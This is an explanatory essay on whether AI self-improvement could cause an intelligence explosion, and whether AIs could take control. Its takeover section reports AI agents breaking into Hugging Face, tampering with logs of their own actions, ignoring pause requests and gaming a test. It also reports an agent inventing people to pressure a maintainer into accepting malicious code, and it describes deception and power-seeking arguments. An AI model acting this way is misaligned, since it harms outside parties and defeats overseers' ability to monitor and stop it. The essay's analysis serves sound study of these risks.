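Ho and Whitfill acknowledge flaws in their data. Counting only language papers misses work from other fields that language models use, such as residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network and owe much to computer vision. But counting all AI papers includes many irrelevant ones. For software quality, they had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume steady progress. The values of λ also look too high, averaging 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, but hope that the ratio is more reliable than its parts.

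Chan and colleagues give another reason to suspect that the estimates of r are too high. Computing power grew quickly over the period the data cover, and some advances depend on it. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have come from more computing power.

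Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without counting papers. From late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's computing budget grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while language-model software improved at about 1.1. With computing power weighted at two thirds and staff at one third, research inputs grew at 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method ignores all work outside OpenAI, but its disagreement with the paper counts shows how uncertain r remains.

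### Ten times faster in 17 months?

Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to work out how fast an explosion could be. They averaged the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Better software currently halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about every 4.5 months. After full automation, each doubling of software quality would multiply the pace by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling would take 76% as long. The pace would reach ten times today's after about eight and a half doublings, which would take 17 months.

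The calculation starts when AI can do all the research, and it assumes that r stays constant and nothing else runs short. The table gives results from the same method for other values of r, keeping β at 1.01.

| r | Time until progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never (each doubling takes 7% longer) | – |
| 1.1 | 5 years | 8 billion-fold |
| 1.2 | 31 months | 90,000-fold |
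| 1.39 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.9 | 9 months | 13-fold |

An r slightly above 1 may not be enough in practice. At 1.1, software would have to become eight billion times more efficient before progress was ten times faster, and it could easily hit a physical limit first. At 1.9, it would have to become only 13 times more efficient, which is much more plausible. Near any physical limit r must fall below 1, but nobody knows how far away the limits are. Ord also lists lower ceilings that an explosion might reach, such as the best possible neural network, the best possible silicon chip, or the information in the available training data.

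### Does the curve reach infinity?

Chan and colleagues calculate that infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 19 months. This is hyperbolic growth again, and they treat the date of its mathematical singularity as the point where the model fails. Ord shows that the singularity disappears much earlier in the argument, once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

The equation treats progress as continuous, as if every small gain instantly sped up the search for the next. But developers have to train, test and deploy a new system before it can help with research. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, however short, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total on that date is also finite, no matter how quickly the gains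 grow from round to round.

A mathematical singularity is possible only if the rounds of improvement shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Rounds that halve in length each time, as in Solomonoff's model, meet this condition. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. About 12,400 of them fill ten years, and with enough rounds the total passes any number of years. If the rounds do shorten fast enough, the gains can be small, because adding the same fixed amount each round would still produce infinity by the end of that time.

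Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite its own supporting software in seconds, but such changes soon stop helping if the underlying model stays the same. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

Progress can be extremely fast even without a mathematical singularity. Li and colleagues studied a version of the equation in which each improvement takes a fixed time to reach the AI workforce. With r at 1.39, a three-month delay keeps software quality from ever becoming infinite, but in the long run its number of digits still doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that was 100 times better than today's would be 10,000 times better after about six months and 100 million times better after about a year, though no real software could follow that curve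 for long.

Ord thinks that a real explosion could pass through several phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves at an exponential rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round, so the growth rate rises.
3. The rounds become as short as they can, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
4. AI approaches a ceiling and progress levels off, giving the whole curve an S shape.

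Only the second phase has the rising growth rate that people usually associate with a singularity. The third phase could still transform the world, because a steady tenfold speed-up would produce ten years of ordinary AI progress every year.

### How uncertain would the date be?

Knowing r exactly would still not let anyone predict the date of an explosion with much confidence, because breakthroughs arrive irregularly. Li and colleagues replaced the smooth curve with improvements that arrive at random times, but more often as software gets better. They then used the central estimates from Chan and colleagues to calculate when the model reaches infinity. Their numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development.

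| Size of each improvement | Average date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

If progress comes from many small improvements, the short and long waits between them cancel out, but if it comes from a few large ones, a single late breakthrough can delay everything. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, where a new training method may be worth hundreds of small fixes.

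In this model, the forecast's relative uncertainty also stays the same as the date approaches. If each improvement doubles software quality and the average remaining wait is twelve months, the 90% range is about 6 to 20 months. When the average wait falls to one month, the range is about two to seven weeks.

Uncertainty about r makes the forecast much less reliable. Li and colleagues tried a spread of values that matches one of the published ranges, 0.73 to 2.09, and found a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait in the model is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. Values of r barely above 1 cause these long waits, so even if an explosion were certain to follow full automation, it might not follow soon.

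Li and colleagues also asked how long an ideal observer would need to tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. This observer sees every improvement as it happens, knows the normal rate of progress, and accepts a 5% chance of error. If each improvement is 1%, the observer needs to see 130 of them, which takes under seven months and leaves about ten more months. If each one doubles software quality, the observer needs to see nine, which takes 17 months and leaves less than two months. Real observers see far less, so the first clear statistical sign of an explosion could come late.

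### What could slow the loop?

Four constraints could stop or weaken the loop, even if r is otherwise high enough. The data most directly support the limit on computing power for experiments. Researchers usually test ideas by training models, and a larger AI workforce would have to share the same computers. Ho and Whitfill infer from company spending that computing power supplies about two thirds of the research input. If AI multiplies the labour while the computers stay the same, only the remaining third grows under a standard economic formula. That cuts r to a third, so estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for an explosion.

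This result depends heavily on the formula. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers another formula, in which a shortage of one input limits what any amount of the other can achieve. The limit depends on a number called ρ (rho), which measures how well labour can replace computing power. With a ρ of −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress about 30 times. If both inputs have equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 4 times for a ρ of −0.5 and about 1,000 times for −0.1. Davidson quotes researchers at Epoch AI as saying that nobody has a good estimate of ρ.

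One argument for a high ceiling is that the ratio of researchers to computing power has already changed enormously without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this a persuasive objection to the simple formula, but said in replies to comments on the post that it was less persuasive if research needs experiments almost as large as the biggest training runs.

The answer depends mainly on how large those experiments need to be. If results from small experiments carry over to large models, a clever workforce can learn a lot from a fixed stock of computers. If they don't, experiments need more computing power each time the largest models grow, and additional researchers soon have nothing to run. Ho and Whitfill report that a 2025 analysis of company data gave opposite results under these two assumptions. Developers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, which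 makes the loop more plausible, but many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Computing power still limits the pace even in the fully self-improving future that Anthropic describes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

A shortage of training data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028. Developers have partly compensated with reinforcement learning, which suits AI research because a system can quickly measure the effect of a code change. It is harder to use in biology, where feedback may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A data shortage therefore seems more likely to limit what an intelligence explosion produces than to prevent one.

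Tasks that AI cannot do become more important as it takes over the rest. If people must still do 10% of the work, measured by the time it takes now, and AI does the other 90% instantly, the project goes only ten times faster. If people must do 1%, it goes a hundred times faster. A tenfold speedup therefore requires AI to take over at least nine tenths of the work and do its share almost instantly. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an explosion can still happen if automation advances quickly enough, but that result allows hardware to improve as well. They know of no data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate.

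Training time puts a lower limit on Ord's generation time. The largest training runs can take three months or more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have made training more efficient and could keep shortening these runs. Developers can also keep improving a finished model instead of training a new one from scratch. But a company whose software becomes twice as efficient has to choose between training an equally good model in half the time and training a better model in the same time.

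A workforce of any size also has to wait for results, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard equation leaves out these delays, so it implies that an unlimited number of top researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes.

Training time and a lack of data would probably slow runaway progress but not rule it out. A shortage of computing power or human tasks that prove hard to automate could prevent it altogether, and these two limits are the least well measured.

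### What have AI companies measured?

AI already does much of the work inside the companies that build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Chan and colleagues cite a later Anthropic figure showing that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

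OpenAI reported similar changes in September. Until June, its research organisation's AI agents ran for less time than its people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

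Anthropic tests research ability more directly by giving each new model a program that trains a small AI and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

In another Anthropic experiment, groups of Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results on a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method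 did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Both the speed test and the supervision experiment had a clear score to improve. Choosing a research direction has no such score, and people still do most of it. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models to suggest a better next step. An AI judge that knew how each session had ended preferred the best model's suggestion over the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test favors the models because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice had been poor, so the improvement over five months is more informative than either score. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a tiny share of what agents wrote, and people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

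### How much faster is progress as a whole?

Writing eight times as much code does not make research eight times faster, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR (2026) suggests several reasons. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. It also speeds up minor projects, perhaps by more than 20 times, but nobody would have bothered with these projects before, and their code may be only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Some researchers may also be writing programs because it has become fun.

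In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. It estimated that the overall effect on its research and development was well short of a doubling. Both estimates can be right because research also needs computing power, which AI assistance does not increase.

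Experts disagree about how much more productive the staff would have to be before overall AI progress doubled in speed. METR's note gives a guess of about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 times, and puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at about 8. Anthropic estimated about 40 times, roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. If Anthropic is right, its staff are nowhere near doubling the pace. The fourfold gain that the staff reported would already be past the threshold if METR is right, and close to it if Redwood Research is right. The disagreement is again about computing power, because a company short of computers gains little from faster researchers.

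Results from the models do show an acceleration. Anthropic tracks its models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the jump that came with Mythos Preview. Progress became 1.86 times faster if the new trend starts with one earlier model, and 4.28 times faster if it starts with the next, released only two months before Mythos Preview. The estimates differ so much because they rest on very few models. According to the same analysis, Mythos Preview also seems to belong to a new, larger class of model, so the jump may have come partly from extra computing power and may not last. In a later investigation at Anthropic, which ran until October, METR found that progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI's contribution.

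### Is this a runaway?

The figures show that AI is speeding up AI research, but not that a runaway has begun. In a runaway, progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. Companies are still adding both, so nobody can yet tell whether progress would accelerate without that growth. OpenAI, for example, reports that each of its researchers ran more experiments in 2026 than before, but notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that AI's productivity gains had not reached the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration, but that the newest systems were probably approaching it.

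A doubling of speed could lead to very different futures. AI might take over the easiest half of the work, double the pace, and then leave people with the tasks it can't do. Or it might double the pace again within a year, and again a few months later. Ord adds that a rising growth rate doesn't by itself imply a mathematical singularity. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would eventually outgrow every exponential curve but still be finite on every date.

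Better evidence is possible, though most of it would have to come from the companies. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing their progress, which would show directly how much limited computing power slows research. They also want experiments on whether methods that work in small models work in large ones. Ord suggests that companies report how long each round of training takes. Unlike a count of lines of code, these figures could help show whether the loop is speeding up. It would be if the rounds were getting much shorter while the gain from each one held steady.

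## Would AIs quickly take control?

AIs would quickly take control only if their goals conflicted with people's, they gathered power to reach those goals, at least one of them gained an overwhelming lead, and nobody could stop it. Incidents in 2026 give some support to the first two conditions. They are much weaker evidence for the last two, because people could still shut down the systems in every known case. People could also lose control slowly, without any AI seizing it.

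### Four different outcomes

The popular story runs together four outcomes that have different causes.

| Outcome | Who makes the big decisions | Must AI goals conflict with people's? | Does it need a sudden jump in AI ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs seize power | AIs | Yes | Probably |
| People hand power over step by step | AIs, in practice | No | No |
| A small group rules through AI | A few people | No | No, but a jump would help them |
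| People stay in charge | Voters, governments and firms | No | No |

The risk that a small group could use AI to seize power gets less attention than a machine uprising, though history has many examples of people seeking to rule. A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and some dictators have fallen when those people refused orders. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the work of the state could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Making AI obedient does not remove this danger, because the people giving the orders may be the ones seeking power. OpenAI argues that commercial competition limits the concentration of power, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Competition can do this only while the competitors have fairly similar capabilities.

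### The argument for a rapid takeover

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the best-known version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect that superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument with how an AI gets its goals. A goal here is an outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards, whether or not the system has feelings about it. Engineers train a neural network by selecting for behaviour that scores well, not by writing goals into it, and many goals could produce the same scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which shaped people to leave descendants. A taste for sugar once helped people do so, but they now satisfy it with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise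 end up steering towards something that only happened to go along with helpfulness during training.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A neural network could fit its training data in countless ways that would fail on new data, yet trained networks usually work well on new data. We can therefore infer little about which goals training will produce from the number of bad goals an AI could have. This is a strong objection to the claim that alien goals are nearly certain, but it doesn't show that training produces the goals the designers intended, and even a small mismatch might matter a great deal in a very powerful system.

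The next step in the argument is that power helps with almost any goal. Whether an AI aims to prove theorems, make money or cure a disease, it will do better with more computers and with nobody able to switch it off. Turner and colleagues proved a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They showed that in many simplified environments, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep as many options open as possible, which includes avoiding shutdown. The theorem applies to perfect planners with randomly chosen goals, and present AI systems meet neither condition. An AI whose task takes an afternoon may also have little use for power, since it would finish long before a takeover could help. Supporters of the argument reply that companies are training agents to work for days or weeks, because customers will pay more for them.

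An AI could want power and still be too weak to take it, so the argument also depends on a decisive lead. When progress is fast, a lead of a few months can be a large one. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. If AI progress ran ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. As discussed in the previous section, the evidence for such a fast takeoff is suggestive but weak. Even a large technical lead may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, and it did not take over the world. Supporters of the argument would reply that the United States chose to hold back, and that it lacked the means to occupy the Soviet Union, whereas a superintelligence could perhaps invent such means.

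Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would defeat human resistance, though they don't claim to know how. They compare this to predicting that Deep Blue would beat a poor chess player without knowing which moves it would make. An AI that expected to win later would have a reason to behave well until then, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. They also think people would get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence. Engineers can test safety methods on systems too weak to take over, but they can't be sure the methods will work on a stronger system until they build it, and a failure then would be permanent.

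The *AI 2027* scenario describes how such a takeover might happen. Late in 2027, the leading American company finds signs that its best AI is working against it, while a Chinese competitor is only a few months behind. In one ending, the company keeps using the AI, which designs a successor loyal to it rather than to the company. The successor wins the government's trust and strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and both countries let their AIs build huge numbers of robots. In 2030, when the AIs no longer need human workers, they kill almost everyone. In the other ending, the company slows down and builds an AI that people can understand and control, but a small committee of executives and officials directs the world's most powerful technology.

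Even in the takeover ending, AI takes control more slowly than the ending's reputation suggests. For more than two years after superintelligence arrives, people still run the economy and could, in principle, change course. They don't, because the AI appears to be serving them well and each country fears falling behind the other. The scenario therefore depends on successful deception and political rivalry as much as on fast AI progress.

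### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of this work, people would lose much of their bargaining power.

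A government that depends on income taxes has to keep its population healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it would have less reason to, much as some oil-rich governments can neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need. Those companies would also have more money to spend on influencing laws, and AI systems would produce much of the news and entertainment that shapes how people vote. If people lost influence in one area, they would find it harder to recover influence in the others.

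Each step toward handing control to AIs could look sensible to the person taking it. Suppose one firm's managers check every decision its AI makes, while a competitor's managers stop checking because their AI is usually right. The competitor will be faster and cheaper, so the careful firm has to copy it or lose business. Armies and governments face similar pressure. People could end up unable to run the systems they depend on without anyone having chosen that result.

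One reply is that people would still have votes and property, and could ask well-behaved AIs to protect their interests. Retired people do little paid work, but many governments treat them generously because they vote. This is only partly reassuring, because retired people live in societies that still need their children's labour. It is unclear how long political rights would last if no human group had any economic leverage.

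OpenAI's leaders accept part of this argument. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote at the end of November 2026 that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system, one that acts as people intend, if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, InfoCom reported. AI research may be an early case of the handover. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunities and expertise to spot problems.

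### What happened in 2026?

According to Chan and colleagues' summary, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately on cybersecurity tests in July 2026 cooperated, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and said that it had isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed the company's largest training runs.

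Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to pressure a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute found no resulting harm and has since tightened its monitoring and its control of internet access.

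Anthropic has described four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Meta disclosed one incident of its own, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office.

People who fear a takeover think two findings confirm their claims about goals and power. AISI's agent deceived without being told to, and the institute concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. OpenAI found that some of its agents abandoned their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, which they called a "swarm". This is roughly what the argument about power predicts, and it happened in systems much weaker than superintelligence.

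Sceptics point to the unusual conditions. Marcus argues that a person at OpenAI launched the test, and that the attack would not have happened behind a physical firewall or with the company's ordinary safeguards on. AISI had also switched off safety filters and allowed internet access, and some of its agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible. The institute is still unsure when the agent knew it was dealing with real people. At OpenAI, none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

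The agents also seem to have been motivated less by ambition than by a desire to pass a test. Most of them already had the right answer, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found it. The extra days of work didn't improve their scores. This should reassure anyone who feared a secret plan for world domination, but it also shows that an ordinary instruction to solve a problem can lead to a serious attack on an outsider when a system pursues it too persistently.

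No one yet knows how often such behaviour would occur in normal use. AISI stresses that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions. The computer scientist Philip Torr told Scientific American that unforeseen events of this kind will become more common.

### Could people or other AIs stop it?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power. A very capable AI has power only over the things people let it control, and people can limit its access, monitor it and add fail-safes, as they do with other dangerous technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect gradual adoption, so an AI that carried out orders in disastrous ways would fail at many minor jobs before anyone trusted it with an important one.

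Supporters of the takeover argument reply that a deceptive AI would do the minor jobs well. They also point out that AI companies use their newest systems before anyone else, so slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection. In a joint article in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether such systems are near and how much control people would give them.

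Other AIs might also restrain a dangerous one. If several companies have systems of similar ability, each company can use its own to look for attacks by the others, and no single system can easily defeat all the rest. The usual reply is that AIs might cooperate against people, as the American and Chinese systems do in *AI 2027*. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents working on different tasks can cooperate without permission, but most of them were copies of one model. The agents also interfered with each other, and some ignored requests to pause. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether rival systems with different goals could keep a secret agreement for years.

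An AI also needs electricity, spare parts and new chips, all of which depend on people, so killing them early would destroy the AI too. Supporters of the takeover argument accept this, which is why the machines in *AI 2027* wait until they have robots before killing people. This dependence makes rapid extinction much less likely than rapid loss of control. An AI that could pay, persuade or threaten people might rule them while still depending on them, as a dictator does with farmers and power-station workers.

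The simplest defence is to switch the system off. Marcus says that people can still do this and that greed is the main reason they don't, but that AI could get out of control in future unless safety improves a lot. People who expect a quick takeover answer that somebody has to notice the problem, know which machines to stop, and be willing to stop them before the AI has copied itself elsewhere.

The 2026 incidents show that noticing AI misbehaviour can take longer than stopping it. OpenAI began stopping the Hugging Face test runs on 19 July, 11 days after its agents had regained access to the internet. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. Anthropic took until August to identify one of its four incidents, which dated from January. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of getting an alert, but its agents had been misbehaving for up to three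 days by then.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got limited internet access during a training exercise that was supposed to be offline. The automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI then paused all training of its most capable models until 1 October. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the company has since built a central system that can halt a model within 35 seconds and blocks every model if the system breaks down.

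Marcus can fairly say that the off switch worked every time, though the opposing side can reply with reason that it worked late and against systems that were not trying very hard to avoid it.

OpenAI's pauses also show that a company will sometimes give up time and money for safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that in August the company stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic said at the time that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. It later delayed early training of new models by six weeks, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety incidents. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping. All these decisions were voluntary, and OpenAI says it makes its own without knowing whether its competitors take similar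 precautions.

### How likely do people think it is?

Some of the strongest warnings come from people who work on AI. Klainerman recounts that in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of risking human extinction. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Samuel Marks supported the warning, saying that senior staff were more worried than junior staff and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

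In November, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal discussions. Their two main worries were that training rewards models for gaming their tests and that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called such fears a distraction but said that the labs would have to shut down if their models proved unsafe.

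These insiders have seen systems that outsiders have not, so their alarm should be taken seriously. But it is hard to know how typical they are, because the companies employ thousands of people and the worried ones have more reason to talk to a journalist.

Surveys reach more people, but their results depend heavily on wording. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked different groups of AI researchers three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction alone and spent months trying to persuade one another. The table also includes well-known personal estimates from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and from Amodei.

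| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | Median 10%, mean 19% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
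| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Hinton, 2024 | AI causes human extinction within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |

The researchers' answers are inconsistent in the same way as their dates for human-level AI. A disaster caused by loss of control can't be more likely than a disaster caused by AI in any way, but the median answer was twice as high in the group asked about loss of control. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. A minority of respondents gave very high figures, which raised the means far above the medians.

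The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to make his estimate easier to check by splitting it into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he considered the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 and gave each step a probability that assumed the earlier ones:

1. Building AI that can plan and act with advanced skills becomes possible and affordable: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build it: 80%.
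3. Building a version that won't seek power in unwanted ways is much harder than building one that will, though both are attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of these systems seek power on a large and harmful scale: 65%.
5. This grows until people permanently lose nearly all their power: 40%.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Raising the third, fourth and fifth to 80% would bring the result to about 25%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Yudkowsky has long objected to this method, arguing that people who split an event into many steps tend to give each step too low a probability, which makes the total far too small. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon, while LeCun has put the chance of extinction below 0.01%.

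Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers, because there is no record of similar events to count and no tested theory to calculate from. They are right that the figures are not measurements, but the figures show that concern is common among people who know the field, and that few of them regard extinction as the most likely outcome. They provide almost no evidence about a quick takeover, because none of the questions were about how fast people would lose control.

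### What would a slow takeoff change?

A slow takeoff would most weaken the claim that one AI gains a decisive lead. If progress stays near its present pace, a system four months ahead of its rivals is better by four months of progress, and the rivals will soon have the same abilities.

Extra years would also weaken the claim that nobody could resist. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine. In such cases, more time would help defenders more than attackers. AI might also become superhuman at hacking and mathematics long before it was superhuman at everything, which would give governments an earlier warning and more time to act on it. American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill within weeks of the summer's incidents, but a bill takes far longer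 to become law and change what companies do.

The claim that AI goals will conflict with people's would be weakened less. Developers would have more failures to learn from, as OpenAI and AISI did in 2026, and more time to find their causes. But they might fix only the behaviour they could see, and Yudkowsky and Soares would still expect the final, stronger system to differ from everything tested before it. Their fictional AI gains a great deal of power before it makes itself much smarter, because it can't yet be sure that a smarter successor would share its goals.

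Power would be just as useful for most goals whether AI progressed quickly or slowly. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a fast takeoff, and a slow one would give firms and governments more years to hand over decisions that they would find hard to take back.

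## How much can greater intelligence speed up science and engineering?

Greater intelligence can speed up research enormously when the only thing missing is an idea. It helps much less when people have to wait for an experiment or a construction project, and it can't help at all if physical law forbids the result. In the popular singularity story, which leaves out these differences, a clever enough machine can solve any problem.

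### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, who named the Maes-Garreau law, calls this assumption "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, he asks what would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and answers "not much". He contrasts this with a scenario popular among singularity enthusiasts, in which the AI takes over the internet's spare computers within hours and learns to design artificial proteins a few hours later. It orders the proteins from laboratories by email, and two days later they assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced ones.

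Kelly thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can discover how a cell ages just by reading all the existing research, because scientists haven't yet made many of the measurements they need. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and faster thinking doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Kelly accepts that AI would accelerate science, but not that discoveries would arrive within a day or even a year.

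He is right about experiments, but he underestimates how much people can learn from data they already have. Astronomers knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 without a new measurement of it. AI has made smaller discoveries this way. Inc. Russia reports that in 2026 the historian Mark Humphries asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra who had drawn an unsigned album of Canadian scenes from 1808. In 22 minutes the model named a French viscount, based partly on a footnote in a 2014 dissertation. Humphries then had to request the archive's documents, where he found the viscount's diary entry about making one of the drawings.

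### Where does extra intelligence pay?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. A laboratory with too few measurements may gain little from more intelligence, just as an air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots.

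Amodei lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and physical law. To judge the promised technologies, it is simpler to sort the obstacles into three kinds.

| Obstacle | Example | What much greater intelligence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has found the idea | An unproved theorem | Find it, perhaps very quickly |
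| Somebody has to test or build it | A new drug or power station | Reduce the number of attempts and the time each one takes |
| Physical law forbids it | A computer that erases data without using any energy | Nothing, unless people are wrong about the law |

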